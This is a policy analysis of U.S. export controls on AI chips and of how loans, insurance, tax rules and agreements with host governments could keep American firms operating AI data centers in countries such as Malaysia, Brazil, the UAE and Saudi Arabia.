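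Nvidia had started to impose its own conditions before the rule appeared. It reportedly told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This condition applies regardless of nationality but favors American operators in practice, because a global American cloud company already meets it, while a Southeast Asian company that built its business around one Chinese customer may not.

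### Headquarters are a poor test of who operates

The exemption's main weakness is that BIS looks at where a company is headquartered instead of what it does at the site. Morrison Foerster describes the beneficiaries as "ultimate consignees or end users" with an American headquarters or parent. If being the consignee, the company that receives the chips, is enough to qualify, an American investment company could buy the chips and pay a Malaysian firm to run the machines and manage the customer accounts. The chips would enter without a license, but the U.S. government would not gain an American operator. BIS might answer that the Malaysian firm was the real end user. If so, it should say this before companies build data centers that rely on the other reading.

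The test can also miss American firms that operate a data center without owning its chips. In the Lisbon example, the Portuguese owner bought the chips and the American firm runs everything. At a similar site in Johor, chips owned by a Malaysian company might need a license, even if an American firm held the customer accounts. A local company that wanted to avoid the license would have a reason to let the American firm buy the chips. That would strengthen the American position, but host governments that want national ownership may refuse.

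The exemption works better at Brazilian sites like Scala's, where tenants bring their own machines. An American cloud company that leases one of Scala's halls can import its chips without a license, while a Brazilian or Chinese competitor needs one. The advantage goes to the company that controls the accounts, which is the company Washington cares about most.

The license requirement also makes it harder to hand a data center over to a local operator, which may become its most useful effect. U.S. export rules treat a change in an item's end user within a country as a transfer. If an American operator in Malaysia sold its chips to a national telecommunications company, the sale would need a license because the buyer is not American. BIS could refuse the license or require conditions such as access to customer records. Even if the American firm had never owned the chips, BIS might argue that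 a change of operator was a change of end user. The local company would also need licenses for its next generation of chips. These obstacles give the host country a reason to keep the American firm, though they don't require the firm to stay.

The exemption also treats branches and local subsidiaries alike, although the U.S. government has weaker authority over a subsidiary. For example, a company incorporated in Malaysia qualifies if its ultimate parent is in Seattle. Regulators who want to preserve legal authority could favor branches, or ask the parent to promise to produce the subsidiary's records when it receives a valid order.

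### G42 and companies that move

Companies can move their headquarters, and G42 might do so if Emirati officials keep their reported promise to make it an American company. The move would change little under the chip rules inside the UAE, where approved Emirati companies no longer need individual licenses. It would matter a great deal in the five countries, because an American G42 could send chips to Malaysia or Brazil without a license.

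G42's eligibility for the exemption would depend on its ownership. If an Emirati holding company kept control, the ultimate parent would still have its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, and G42 would not be exempt. If G42's shares were spread so widely that it had no parent company, its eligibility would depend on the location of its own headquarters. A large Emirati shareholder might then have considerable influence without affecting the exemption.

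Supporters of the headquarters test can reasonably reply that a genuine move brings the company under American authority. If G42's senior managers, bank accounts and customer records were in the United States, officials could obtain evidence from it and punish it much more easily than they can now. Moving only its official address and a few lawyers would achieve much less. BIS could require senior managers to work in the United States and the company to keep complete customer records there.

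The exemption also assumes that American companies are less likely to divert chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China despite the controls, and they believe that reexports from the United States are the largest source. Their public evidence is mainly trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, probably because many servers travel through other countries. This gap does not directly measure smuggling, because the category includes ordinary servers, and it does not show who sent the chips. But if Nanos and colleagues are even partly right about American reexports, a U.S. headquarters is weak evidence that a buyer will not divert chips.

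The better argument for trusting American operators is that they have more to lose, because the U.S. government can punish them at home. This applies much more to Microsoft or Amazon than to a small, new company formed to buy chips for Johor. BIS could reflect the difference by limiting the exemption to companies it has already examined, much as the validated end-user schemes did.

In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Republican Senator Cotton (2025) suggested measures that depend less on nationality. He asked the department to help Malaysia check who really owns new data center companies, and to consider working with willing companies on software that makes chips harder to divert. Chips with such protections could clear customs faster. He expected less smuggling to bring American companies more business in the region. These measures would reduce diversion through local operators too, but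 they would do little to keep an American firm in charge of a site.

### How host countries and China respond

A country on the list may resent a rule that lets a foreign company import chips freely while its own companies must ask Washington for permission. It could respond by delaying building permits, reserving government contracts for local cloud providers, or requiring foreign operators to take a local partner.

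Malaysia has mostly cooperated so far. It told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the rule, according to Stan. In CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), the minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the rule because they lacked proper records of who had bought chips. The government asked the United States for the importers' names.

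That request gives Washington something to trade. BIS will collect reports on exempt shipments, and American operators know who their customers are. Sharing some of this information could make the rule more useful to Malaysia and reduce its temptation to retaliate. Malaysia may also be cooperating partly out of fear, since BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules.

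Malaysian companies will be hurt more if supplies stop. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean newspaper's report that Nvidia told the makers of its AI servers to stop sending them to the four listed countries in Southeast Asia. Server makers Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there they cannot deliver existing orders, and banks have paused loans for related projects. These reports do not distinguish American buyers from local ones. If suppliers have stopped serving the whole region, the exemption will do little for American operators until deliveries resume. If deliveries resume to exempt buyers first, American operators could gain customers quickly while their competitors wait.

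China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports. American cloud operators do not sell much in China, so Beijing might instead target American companies with more business there.

Before the rule came out, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump for looser controls. According to TechSpot, he argued that American companies competing abroad would help push back against Chinese rivals. Nvidia would profit from wider sales, so his argument deserves caution, but it points to a real weakness in the five-country license. A Malaysian cloud company that cannot get Nvidia chips may buy Huawei's instead. The United States would then lose the influence it gets from supplying chips, and the data center would still not have an American operator.

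The rule's supporters put more weight on denying computing to China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He did not mention the American exemption. Supporters could also reply to Huang that China has had few advanced chips to spare for export, so a Malaysian company refused a license may not find a good substitute soon.

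### How long the advantage could last

That reply becomes weaker as Chinese chips improve. The exemption is valuable only while customers in the five countries want chips that fall under American rules. If local companies could buy comparable chips elsewhere without a license, they would no longer be at a disadvantage. The tighter manufacturing provisions may delay this, but they also give Chinese companies another reason to build factories that do not depend on American technology.

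American policy may change before the technology does. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the government issued a worldwide rule and abandoned it, negotiated a quota for the UAE and then made it unnecessary, drafted another worldwide rule and withdrew it, and chose the five-country license. Owners expect a data center to earn money for much longer than any of these arrangements lasted.

The agencies also disagree. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, said in its press release that the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had written the November rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". McGuire was interpreting the press release, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had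 also publicly accused Commerce of delay. BIS must now decide on licenses under a rule that Commerce apparently did not want.

An American company considering a site in Brazil can rely on the exemption for the chips it is about to import, but much less for the replacements it will need in five years. By then, Brazil may have left the list or gained the same freedom as the UAE.

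## Changing the firm's costs with loans, insurance, taxes and payments

An exemption from chip licenses is worth little to an American company that can earn more with the same chips in Texas. To keep that company abroad, the government may have to lower the foreign site's costs, reduce its risks or bring it more business. How much help the company needs depends on what it expects to spend and earn there.

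### What a 100-megawatt site costs and earns

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a large AI data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A 100-megawatt site would therefore cost about $4.4 billion. These estimates come from American sites, but chips and servers cost about the same everywhere.

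| Item | Amount for 100 megawatts |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $3.0 billion at the start |
| Building, power equipment, cooling and land | $1.4 billion at the start |
| Electricity | About $59 million a year |
| All costs, with the capital spread over its useful life | About $850 million a year |
| Revenue when the site first runs at full capacity | Almost $2.4 billion a year |

The yearly costs come from a second Epoch AI model, which assumes American industrial power prices of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and servers that use 71% of their capacity on average. The model is for a one-gigawatt site, so a smaller site would probably cost slightly more per megawatt.

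The revenue figure comes from *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). They assume that the operator charges $10 an hour for a GB200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, and rents out 70% of the available hours. Revenue falls as newer chips arrive, perhaps to tens of millions of dollars a month. By Epoch AI's cost figures, the site needs about $71 million a month to break even, so it makes most of its profit early.

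Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its whole life, after discounting future income by 6% a year. Opening a year late would reduce that value by $543 million, more than the $441 million the owner would lose if the electricity price doubled. They trust the general pattern more than any single figure, partly because the $10 billion includes a guess about what the site will be worth after 12 years.

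### The gap that war opened in the UAE

The same model, which the Just Security article used to assess the Gulf, compares sites in ten countries. Before the war with Iran, a site in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, mainly because developers could finish it sooner. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs in the two countries and suggests that American companies may have gone to the UAE for subsidies or to protect themselves against delays at home.

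Phillips-Robins and colleagues then modeled a short war and a long one. The short war delays the site by six months, raises construction costs, excluding computing hardware, by 10%, and adds war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. The long war doubles the delay, the percentage increase in construction costs and the insurance rate.

| Scenario | Value compared with a U.S. site | One payment that would close the gap | The same sum paid yearly for 12 years |
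|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 3.5% higher | None | None |
| Short war | 1.7% lower | About $170 million | About $20 million |
| Long war | 7.8% lower | About $780 million | About $93 million |

The payments are percentages of the $10 billion, and the yearly sums use the model's 6% discount rate. Both are after-tax amounts, so if the company had to pay 21% tax on the subsidy, the government would need to pay about $215 million to close the smaller gap.

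Even the long-war figure may be too low. Insuring $4.4 billion of capital at 0.5% costs $22 million a year. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million for each $100 million insured. If that was a yearly price, insuring the whole site would cost $220 million a year. A company would more likely insure a small part of the site and bear the rest of the risk itself, or stay away. The July strikes and Amazon's permanent data losses came after the paper, so the short war no longer looks like the natural assumption.

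The $170 million would make an American company indifferent between Abu Dhabi and Texas. Paying it could draw a site out of the United States without taking one from G42, which faces the same drone threat and insurance premiums. To change who operates a site that the UAE will build anyway, the payment has to make an American company prefer that contract to its next best use of staff, money and chips. Some companies will need less than $170 million, and for others no plausible sum would be enough.

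Keeping a U.S. company as the operator of an existing site should usually cost less than winning a new site. The company has already paid for the building and power equipment, and it gains nothing by leaving while its chips still earn money. The decision is harder when the chips need replacing, which the Carnegie model assumes happens every four years. The next set might cost another $3 billion, so help offered then could change the outcome. Paying a company that installed new chips last year probably wouldn't affect whether it stays.

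### Loans

Two federal agencies could lend for such projects. The U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends to and invests in private projects abroad, mainly in poorer countries. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) helps foreign buyers pay for American goods and services. IFP, a Washington research institute, puts their combined authority at about $305 billion over six years. By comparison, it expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

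Much of the $305 billion is also meant for other uses. EXIM's chair has said he plans to use the agency's remaining $100 billion for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas, according to *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, from the America First Policy Institute. DFC has never committed more than $12 billion in a year and usually funds less than half of a project. Half the cost of one 100-megawatt site would be $2.2 billion, almost a fifth of the most DFC has committed in a year.

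The America First Policy Institute wants the president or Congress to reserve up to a quarter of both agencies' limits, or about $75 billion, for AI exports. If the agencies paid half the cost of each site, that amount would support about 34 sites of 100 megawatts each, or 3.4 gigawatts in total.

A loan is worth much less to the company than its face value, because the company has to repay it. Suppose DFC lent $2.2 billion for ten years at one percentage point below the market interest rate, and the company repaid the principal at the end. The company would save $22 million a year, worth about $162 million today, which would nearly close the short-war gap. But Microsoft can already borrow at close to the government's rate, and the Carnegie model assumes that large cloud companies pay for their data centers out of profits. Cheap loans would therefore help smaller American operators far more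 than the largest ones.

DFC's law makes it easier for the agency to support projects in India, Indonesia and Brazil than in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or most of Europe. Congress told the agency to put poorer countries first, and although it loosened the limits on richer ones in December 2025, it kept extra conditions for them. The agency must also avoid competing with private lenders, so a project that a bank would willingly finance should not qualify.

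DFC's predecessor, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, generally required an American investor. DFC only has to give preference to American sponsors, but it can set stricter terms in a loan contract. It could require an American company to hold the customer accounts and make the loan repayable at once if the owner replaced that company without DFC's consent. The owner would then have to refinance $2.2 billion before it could hand the site to a national telecommunications company. The condition would bind the owner even if the host country's government favored the handover.

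EXIM is less suitable because its purpose is to promote sales of American products, regardless of who uses them. A cheap EXIM loan could help a Malaysian telecommunications company buy Nvidia servers, run them itself and compete with an American cloud provider. The bank can avoid this by lending for American-run cloud services, or to an American company's foreign subsidiary. EXIM also ties its support to how much of an export was made in the United States, which makes servers built around Taiwanese chips harder to support, though Congress created looser terms in 2019 for AI and other fields in which China competes. The same law renewed EXIM's charter only until December 31, 2026. The bank has announced an "ExportAI Initiative" but has not made clear how much it will lend under it.

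### Political risk insurance

DFC also sells insurance against political violence, expropriation and restrictions on moving currency out of a country. IFP argues that this insurance attracts private capital that would not otherwise be invested. It suits places where a project would typically be profitable but could suffer ruinous losses, and many commercial policies exclude war.

DFC normally covers at most $1 billion per project, less than a quarter of the cost of a 100-megawatt site. Paying the company's whole war premium in the model would be worth about $184 million before tax over 12 years, close to the short-war gap. But it would not prevent the delay or customers' losses when a data center burns. If the government charged much less for insurance than the real risk warrants, it would also encourage companies to put more computing within range of Iranian missiles.

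Insurance against expropriation relates more directly to who operates a site. If a host government seized an American company's data center, DFC would compensate the company and take over its claim. The host would then be in a dispute with the U.S. government, which might deter it from seizing the site. But an American operator is more likely to lose a site because the host quietly refuses to renew its contract, and that usually would not count as expropriation. DFC could write a policy that ends when an American company no longer runs the site, but it would not pay that company for losing an ordinary tender.

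### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages of American AI technology abroad. The Commerce Department runs the program. Companies form a consortium to offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security and applications.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists the conditions. Each consortium needs a lead company that is organized under U.S. law, has its principal place of business in the United States and has no foreign parent. Commerce presumes that the package meets its standard for American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from China or another "country of concern".

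Applicants must say who will build, own and operate the package, but the notice does not require the operator to be American. An American software company could lead a consortium in which a Brazilian company runs the data center. In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign "national champion" provide most of the hardware and cloud services in its home country. G42 or Humain might fit that description. The program could therefore help pay for the kind of handover that leaves Washington without an American operator.

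IFP had advised Commerce to count American-run cloud services as exports and, ideally, to give them priority, partly because their operators keep control over who uses the chips. Commerce accepted cloud services in the hardware layer but did not give them priority.

Packages chosen for the program may get diplomatic help, faster export license reviews and referrals to agencies such as DFC and EXIM. However, the International Trade Administration does not guarantee a license or financing, and each lending agency still applies its own rules.

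Commerce still received 78 applications, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), though officials worried about having too few staff for the work. In mid-November the department chose the first 33 consortia for the program, now renamed the American SI Exports Program. One, led by the business software company Salesforce, offers AI agents and data management on American cloud infrastructure (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). A foreign ministry could buy that package without changing who runs its country's data centers.

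A second phase, which opened on November 30, lets companies apply for help with a single deal rather than a full package. A condition about operators would be easier to add in this phase, because Commerce will know the site, the buyer and the competing bids. Without new money or legislation, the department could ask who will hold the customer accounts in each deal and reserve its strongest diplomatic help for deals in which an American company will hold them.

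### Buying the computing

A reliable customer can add more to a site's value than a cheap loan. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises the value of a site by about 8.5%, so about 1% more revenue would close the short-war gap and 4.6% more would close the long-war gap. For the 100-megawatt site, 1% of first-year revenue is about $24 million.

The government can be that customer, and its contract can specify an American operator. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle shares in a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. But Pentagon rules normally require contractors to keep the department's data in the United States or on its own premises, and federal service contracts usually last no more than five years, far less than the life of a building. Having military customers could also make a site a target, as Iranian state media said had happened in Bahrain.

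The State Department could instead buy computing time for a host country's universities and hospitals on an American-run cloud. That would bring the operator business and give the host a reason to keep the operator. But the purchase helps only if the capacity would otherwise sit idle. When customers are competing for accelerators, the operator could sell those hours to someone else, so the government would only be replacing another customer.

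### U.S. tax law

U.S. tax law favors equipment used in the United States. Since 2025, a company can again deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it starts using it, but equipment used mainly abroad does not qualify. For computers used mainly abroad, the company must normally spread the deduction evenly over five years.

At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting $3.0 billion of computing hardware at once saves a company $630 million in tax. Spreading the deduction over five years, with half a year's share in the first and last tax years, saves the same total, but those savings are worth only about $547 million today at a 6% discount rate. The slower schedule therefore costs the company about $83 million for the first set of chips, roughly half the short-war gap.

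This disadvantage applies most clearly when an American company owns the chips abroad directly. If a foreign subsidiary owns them, the U.S. tax rate on most of its profits starts at 12.6%, before a credit for most foreign taxes, so the company may still owe less on a very profitable site than it would at home. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) gives the UAE's general corporate tax rate as 9%, but large multinationals have owed at least 15% there since 2025. A company that serves foreign customers from Virginia can also get a reduced U.S. rate of about 14%. The tax difference between countries is therefore often small.

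Congress could let American operators abroad use the immediate deduction. It has already exempted some equipment from the foreign-use rule, including U.S.-registered ships and certain satellites and undersea cables. It could add an exception for chips that an American company both owns and operates, and require the company to repay the benefit if it hands over the customer accounts within, say, five years. Unlike a loan, the deduction would go to every company that met the definition, including those that weren't considering leaving. It would also remove one of the tax code's few incentives to keep the chips in the United States.

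### India's tax holiday

Host countries offer incentives too. Saudi Arabia gives companies that put their regional headquarters there a 30-year exemption from corporate tax, according to Hajjaji. India's budget of February 2026 promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they provide to customers around the world from data centers in India.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that India's tax holiday could save the owner of an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year sooner. In an optimistic case, it would make India more attractive than the United States. They still consider it a poor use of Indian money, since faster permits and grid connections would attract companies at a lower cost. India had not put the holiday into effect when they wrote in June.

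American companies may keep only part of what they save under India's tax holiday. Suppose a cloud company's foreign subsidiary earns $100 million in India and would normally pay $25 million in Indian tax. Credits for that tax would cancel the U.S. tax on the same income. Under the holiday, the company would pay India nothing but might owe the United States $12.6 million, so it would keep $12.4 million of the saving and the U.S. Treasury would collect the rest. The actual split will depend on how each company arranges its business.

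The tax holiday goes to the provider of the cloud service, whoever owns the building, so it rewards the role that Washington most wants American companies to keep. But the foreign company must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. That reseller may hold the customers' names and payment details, and the American operator may see only the reseller's account.

### Australia and Digicel Pacific

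In October 2021 the Australian phone company Telstra agreed to buy Digicel Pacific, the largest mobile operator in the South Pacific, for $1.6 billion plus up to $250 million more if the business did well. Press reports had named the Chinese state company China Mobile as a possible buyer. The Australian government supplied $1.33 billion through its export credit agency, partly as debt and partly as securities resembling shares. Telstra put in $270 million and received all the ordinary shares.

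The sale closed in July 2022, and Telstra took over networks in Papua New Guinea, Fiji and four other countries. The United States and Japan later each agreed to guarantee $50 million of Australia's financing. Australia got the operator it wanted, and it may get back some of the money because most of it was an investment.

The government provided 83% of the basic price, however, and Telstra could lose no more than its own $270 million. Providing the same share for one 100-megawatt AI data center would take about $3.7 billion. Australia was also helping to buy an established business with millions of customers and few competitors. A phone network needs upgrades too, but the chips that make up most of an AI data center's cost may need replacing within four years. The government could then be asked for similar funding again.

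### Yearly payments to shipowners

Under the Maritime Security Program, which Congress created in 1996, the U.S. government pays the owners of 60 commercial ships to keep them under the American flag with American crews. The owners must make the ships available to the military in a war or national emergency. In 2024 the payments were about $5.3 million per ship, or $318 million in total. That amount would cover the yearly short-war gap for about 15 data centers of 100 megawatts.

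The program has kept its 60 ships available, but the total number of American-flagged ships in international trade still fell from 199 in 1990 to 82 at the end of 2017. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that running a ship under the American flag cost $6.2–6.5 million more a year than running it under a foreign one, while the payment was about $5 million. Shipowners also depended on laws that reserve government cargo for American ships.

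Two features of the program would suit data centers: owners get the money only while they perform the service, and the contract specifies what they owe in return. The program's nationality test is loose, however. Its largest participant is an American subsidiary of the Danish company Maersk, with American managers, and G42 could use a similar structure.

But a ship keeps its nationality wherever it sails, and its owner can send it wherever the Pentagon needs it, while a data center in Johor has to stay in Malaysia. The United States could pay an American company for years to reserve computing there for emergencies, then find when one came that Malaysia had ordered the company to serve local customers first.

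### SubCom and the SeaMeWe-6 cable

SeaMeWe-6 is an undersea cable that runs about 19,000 kilometers between Singapore and France and is owned by a group of telecommunications companies. HMN Technologies, a Chinese company that once belonged to Huawei, offered to build it for about $500 million. The American company SubCom first asked for about 50 percent more than HMN, then cut its price to about $600 million.

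The U.S. Trade and Development Agency offered five telecommunications companies along the route a total of $3.8 million in training grants if the group chose SubCom. American diplomats also warned the members that sanctions on HMN could endanger their investment. In December 2021, the Commerce Department restricted exports to HMN. SubCom won the contract in February 2022. China Telecom and China Mobile then left the project, and Chinese carriers later planned a rival cable.

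A $3.8 million grant cannot explain why buyers accepted a price $100 million higher. The threat of sanctions probably mattered much more, because a cable's owner may fear that customers will avoid it if the supplier is under sanctions. IFP cites the same agency's audited finding that each dollar it spent in 2024 generated $231 in American exports. That ratio can also include sales in which other pressure or a better product made the difference.

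SubCom also only had to build the cable, which the telecommunications companies run. A similar campaign could help an American company win a contract to build a data center or equip it with servers. The campaign would have to last much longer to keep the company there as the operator, since the owner can choose another operator whenever the operating contract ends.

### Paying rich companies for what they would do anyway

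One objection to these payments is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not need them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using that program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The America First Policy Institute worries instead that faster licenses and diplomatic help are too weak to change large companies' plans. Both concerns can be right, because a small incentive may attract only companies that had already decided to go abroad.

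The cost of this waste is easy to calculate if the government pays every company that ends up operating a site:

cost per operator gained = P × p₁ / (p₁ − p₀)

P is the payment to each company. p₀ is the chance that an American company would run the site without the policy, and p₁ is the chance with it. If P is $170 million, raising the chance from 30% to 60% costs $340 million for each operator gained. Raising it from 90% to 95% costs $3.2 billion, because the government changes the decision of only one in every 19 companies it pays.

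This supports IFP's advice to concentrate the money on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and to avoid the European Union and the Gulf, where American companies are already strong or well supported. Similarly, Commerce's April notice says a proposal is generally stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But Commerce does not score applications by a fixed formula, so it can still choose packages for markets where American companies face little competition.

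The cheapest policy tools also carry the least risk of waste. In the Carnegie model, a site that opens three months late loses $178 million of its value, slightly more than the short-war gap. If American diplomats could persuade a host country to connect an American-run data center three months sooner, the company would gain about as much as from a $170 million payment. Even if the company would have come anyway, taxpayers would have paid only for the diplomats' time.

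Where payments are still necessary, the government could award them by auction. The Commerce Department might choose Brazil, set out the duties of an operator there and pay the qualified company that asked for the least. A company that already planned to expand in São Paulo should bid low so as not to lose the contract to a rival. But if there were only two or three bidders, each might guess that it could safely ask for more. Officials would therefore need to decide beforehand how much an American operator in Brazil was worth, and cancel the auction if every bid was higher.

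## Agreeing on operating roles with host governments

An American company could win a U.S. subsidy to run a data center in Brazil and still lose the work if the Brazilian government wanted a local operator. Host governments issue the permits, write the data laws and are often among the largest customers. Many of these governments want their own countries' companies to hold the customer accounts.

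### Why hosts want the role

One concern for host governments is control over data. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is partly a response to three non-EU companies holding over 70% of the European cloud market. The Commission worries that foreign laws could force these companies to hand over data in ways that conflict with European rights. European providers' market share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

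Hosts also fear that Washington could cut them off, and an incident in June 2026 made this easier to imagine. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals anywhere from using two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. Commerce relaxed the controls at the end of the month. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department had by then already let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The order covered AI models rather than data centers, and Americans lost access too. But it came nine days after the Commission proposed its act, and European officials treated it as proof that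 they were right.

The third motive is industrial. Saudi Arabia's Humain, chaired by the crown prince, wants to handle 7% of the world's AI work by 2030, so it has good reason to learn to run data centers itself. IFP observes that most countries want American technology without depending on it, and that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to keep both the United States and China as suppliers.

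These motives call for different concessions. Encryption may satisfy a government that worries about its data, but it does nothing for one that fears being cut off from the service. That government will want to be able to keep the service running on its own. A government that wants a national cloud industry may insist on the operating contract.

### Who runs what

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares four Gulf projects by who controls each part. The table adds the best-known arrangements in Europe and China.

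| Arrangement | Who runs the cloud | What the local side controls | What Washington could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, UAE | Microsoft | G42 owns and runs the buildings | Customer records, and the ability to close accounts |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies, as planned | G42 owns and runs the site | The same, if the plan holds |
| AWS–Humain, Saudi Arabia | AWS | Humain invests and builds AI models; the building's owner is not public | The same |
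| Nvidia–Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Everything on site | Future chips and updates |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Germany | AWS, through German companies | Local managers and staff, who work for AWS | Probably customer records, after a legal fight |
| Bleu, France | Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini | Day-to-day operations | Microsoft's updates |
| S3NS, France | S3NS, which Thales controls | Day-to-day operations | Google's updates |
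| AWS and Azure in China | Sinnet, NWCD and 21Vianet | Day-to-day operations | American updates and licenses |

### The Gulf

When Chavez wrote in October 2025, only the Microsoft–G42 partnership had a binding security agreement between the companies. Stargate UAE relied on a general partnership between the U.S. and UAE governments, whose detailed security terms remained unsettled. The two Saudi projects had neither kind of agreement, so oversight depended on U.S. export controls, Saudi rules and the companies' own compliance staff.

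Export controls now give Washington less power to set conditions in the UAE. U.S. officials had expected to use licenses to demand usage logs, audits and a right of inspection. Since July 2026, approved companies there no longer need a license for each delivery. Washington can still set terms when it approves a company, but it will have fewer chances to tighten them as a site grows.

A data center can expand through a series of seemingly minor additions until it is far larger than anything U.S. officials evaluated, which Chavez calls drift. For example, an operator might start with 100,000 licensed GPUs, then add a few thousand more, some cooling equipment and another building. An agreement could prevent drift by requiring a new review whenever capacity grows by, say, a quarter.

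In Saudi Arabia, Humain is trying two models. AWS will run the cloud on its own servers in their joint "AI Zone", for which the partners said in November 2025 they planned up to 150,000 accelerators. Humain will run its Nvidia sites alone, starting with 18,000 chips, which fit within the export approval it received that month. Humain can watch how AWS works, build up its own staff and later put new capacity wherever it has more control. AWS's losses in Bahrain and the UAE this year may speed up Humain's move toward sites it controls if they make AWS more cautious about the region.

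### The Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. G42 had past ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies, so the partners signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between the two companies, though both governments had a say in it. The text is unpublished, so Chavez pieced together its terms from public statements and news reports.

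G42 agreed to check its customers' identities and keep out Chinese entities. Microsoft and G42 both promised to follow U.S. export law and protect the technology from diversion. A joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review risks and both companies' compliance. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can seek financial penalties and take the dispute to arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault", a separate locked area with its own access controls, for the most advanced chips and for model weights.

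The agreement is better than any publicly known terms for the other three projects, but it relies on Microsoft to enforce it. Microsoft would have to bring an arbitration case against a major customer that it partly owns. The U.S. government is not a party to the agreement, so it probably could not bring a case itself. The committee meets only four times a year, so a 90-day training run might finish before the committee discussed it. Microsoft's engineers could act sooner, because they run the cloud and can close an account the same day. The contract is most useful as a deterrent and as written proof of what G42 promised.

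It also appears to cover only the Azure cloud that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings. It doesn't cover G42's projects with other suppliers, or apparently some projects that use Microsoft technology but that Microsoft doesn't operate. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies voluntarily, so it might be able to reverse those decisions without breaking the contract.

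A stronger agreement would make the U.S. government a party with its own right to start arbitration, cover every site that shares staff or networks with the American-run site, and let both governments see the committee's minutes. The UAE had more reason to accept such terms when it needed a license for every shipment. The next host that needs licenses, perhaps Malaysia or Brazil, might still accept these terms in return for chips.

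### Europe

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon owns it through German companies with local managers and plans to spend €7.8 billion on it by 2040. It has its own accounts and billing, and Amazon says it could keep running even if it lost contact with the rest of the world. Local staff can get a copy of the source code they would need in an emergency.

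Amazon has therefore made a cut-off harder while keeping the operating role. U.S. officials could still order the American parent to produce records, but if the German managers refused to cooperate, a court would have to decide whether Amazon controlled the data.

Bleu and S3NS go further. The phone company Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini created Bleu to run Microsoft's cloud and office software. S3NS, a subsidiary of the defense company Thales, runs Google's cloud technology. Both target customers whose providers must meet SecNumCloud, a French government security standard that limits non-European shareholders to owning 24% of a provider each and 39% together. S3NS met the standard in December 2025. Microsoft and Google only license the software, so, as in the handover near Lisbon, the U.S. government could do little except stop the updates.

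The European Commission's act would sort clouds for public bodies into four levels along similar lines. The table combines the criteria in the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) with Mondaq's report of the Commission's assumptions about how much public-sector work belongs at each level. ICLE, a law and economics research center, gives 10% for the two highest levels together, so the figure for level 3 is 10% minus the figure for level 4.

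| Level | Main requirement | Share of public-sector work | Likely fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, equipment and data in the EU | About 70% | American companies' European regions |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, and safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | About 20% | AWS European Sovereign Cloud, if auditors accept its safeguards |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission approves the foreign country | About 9% | Bleu and S3NS |
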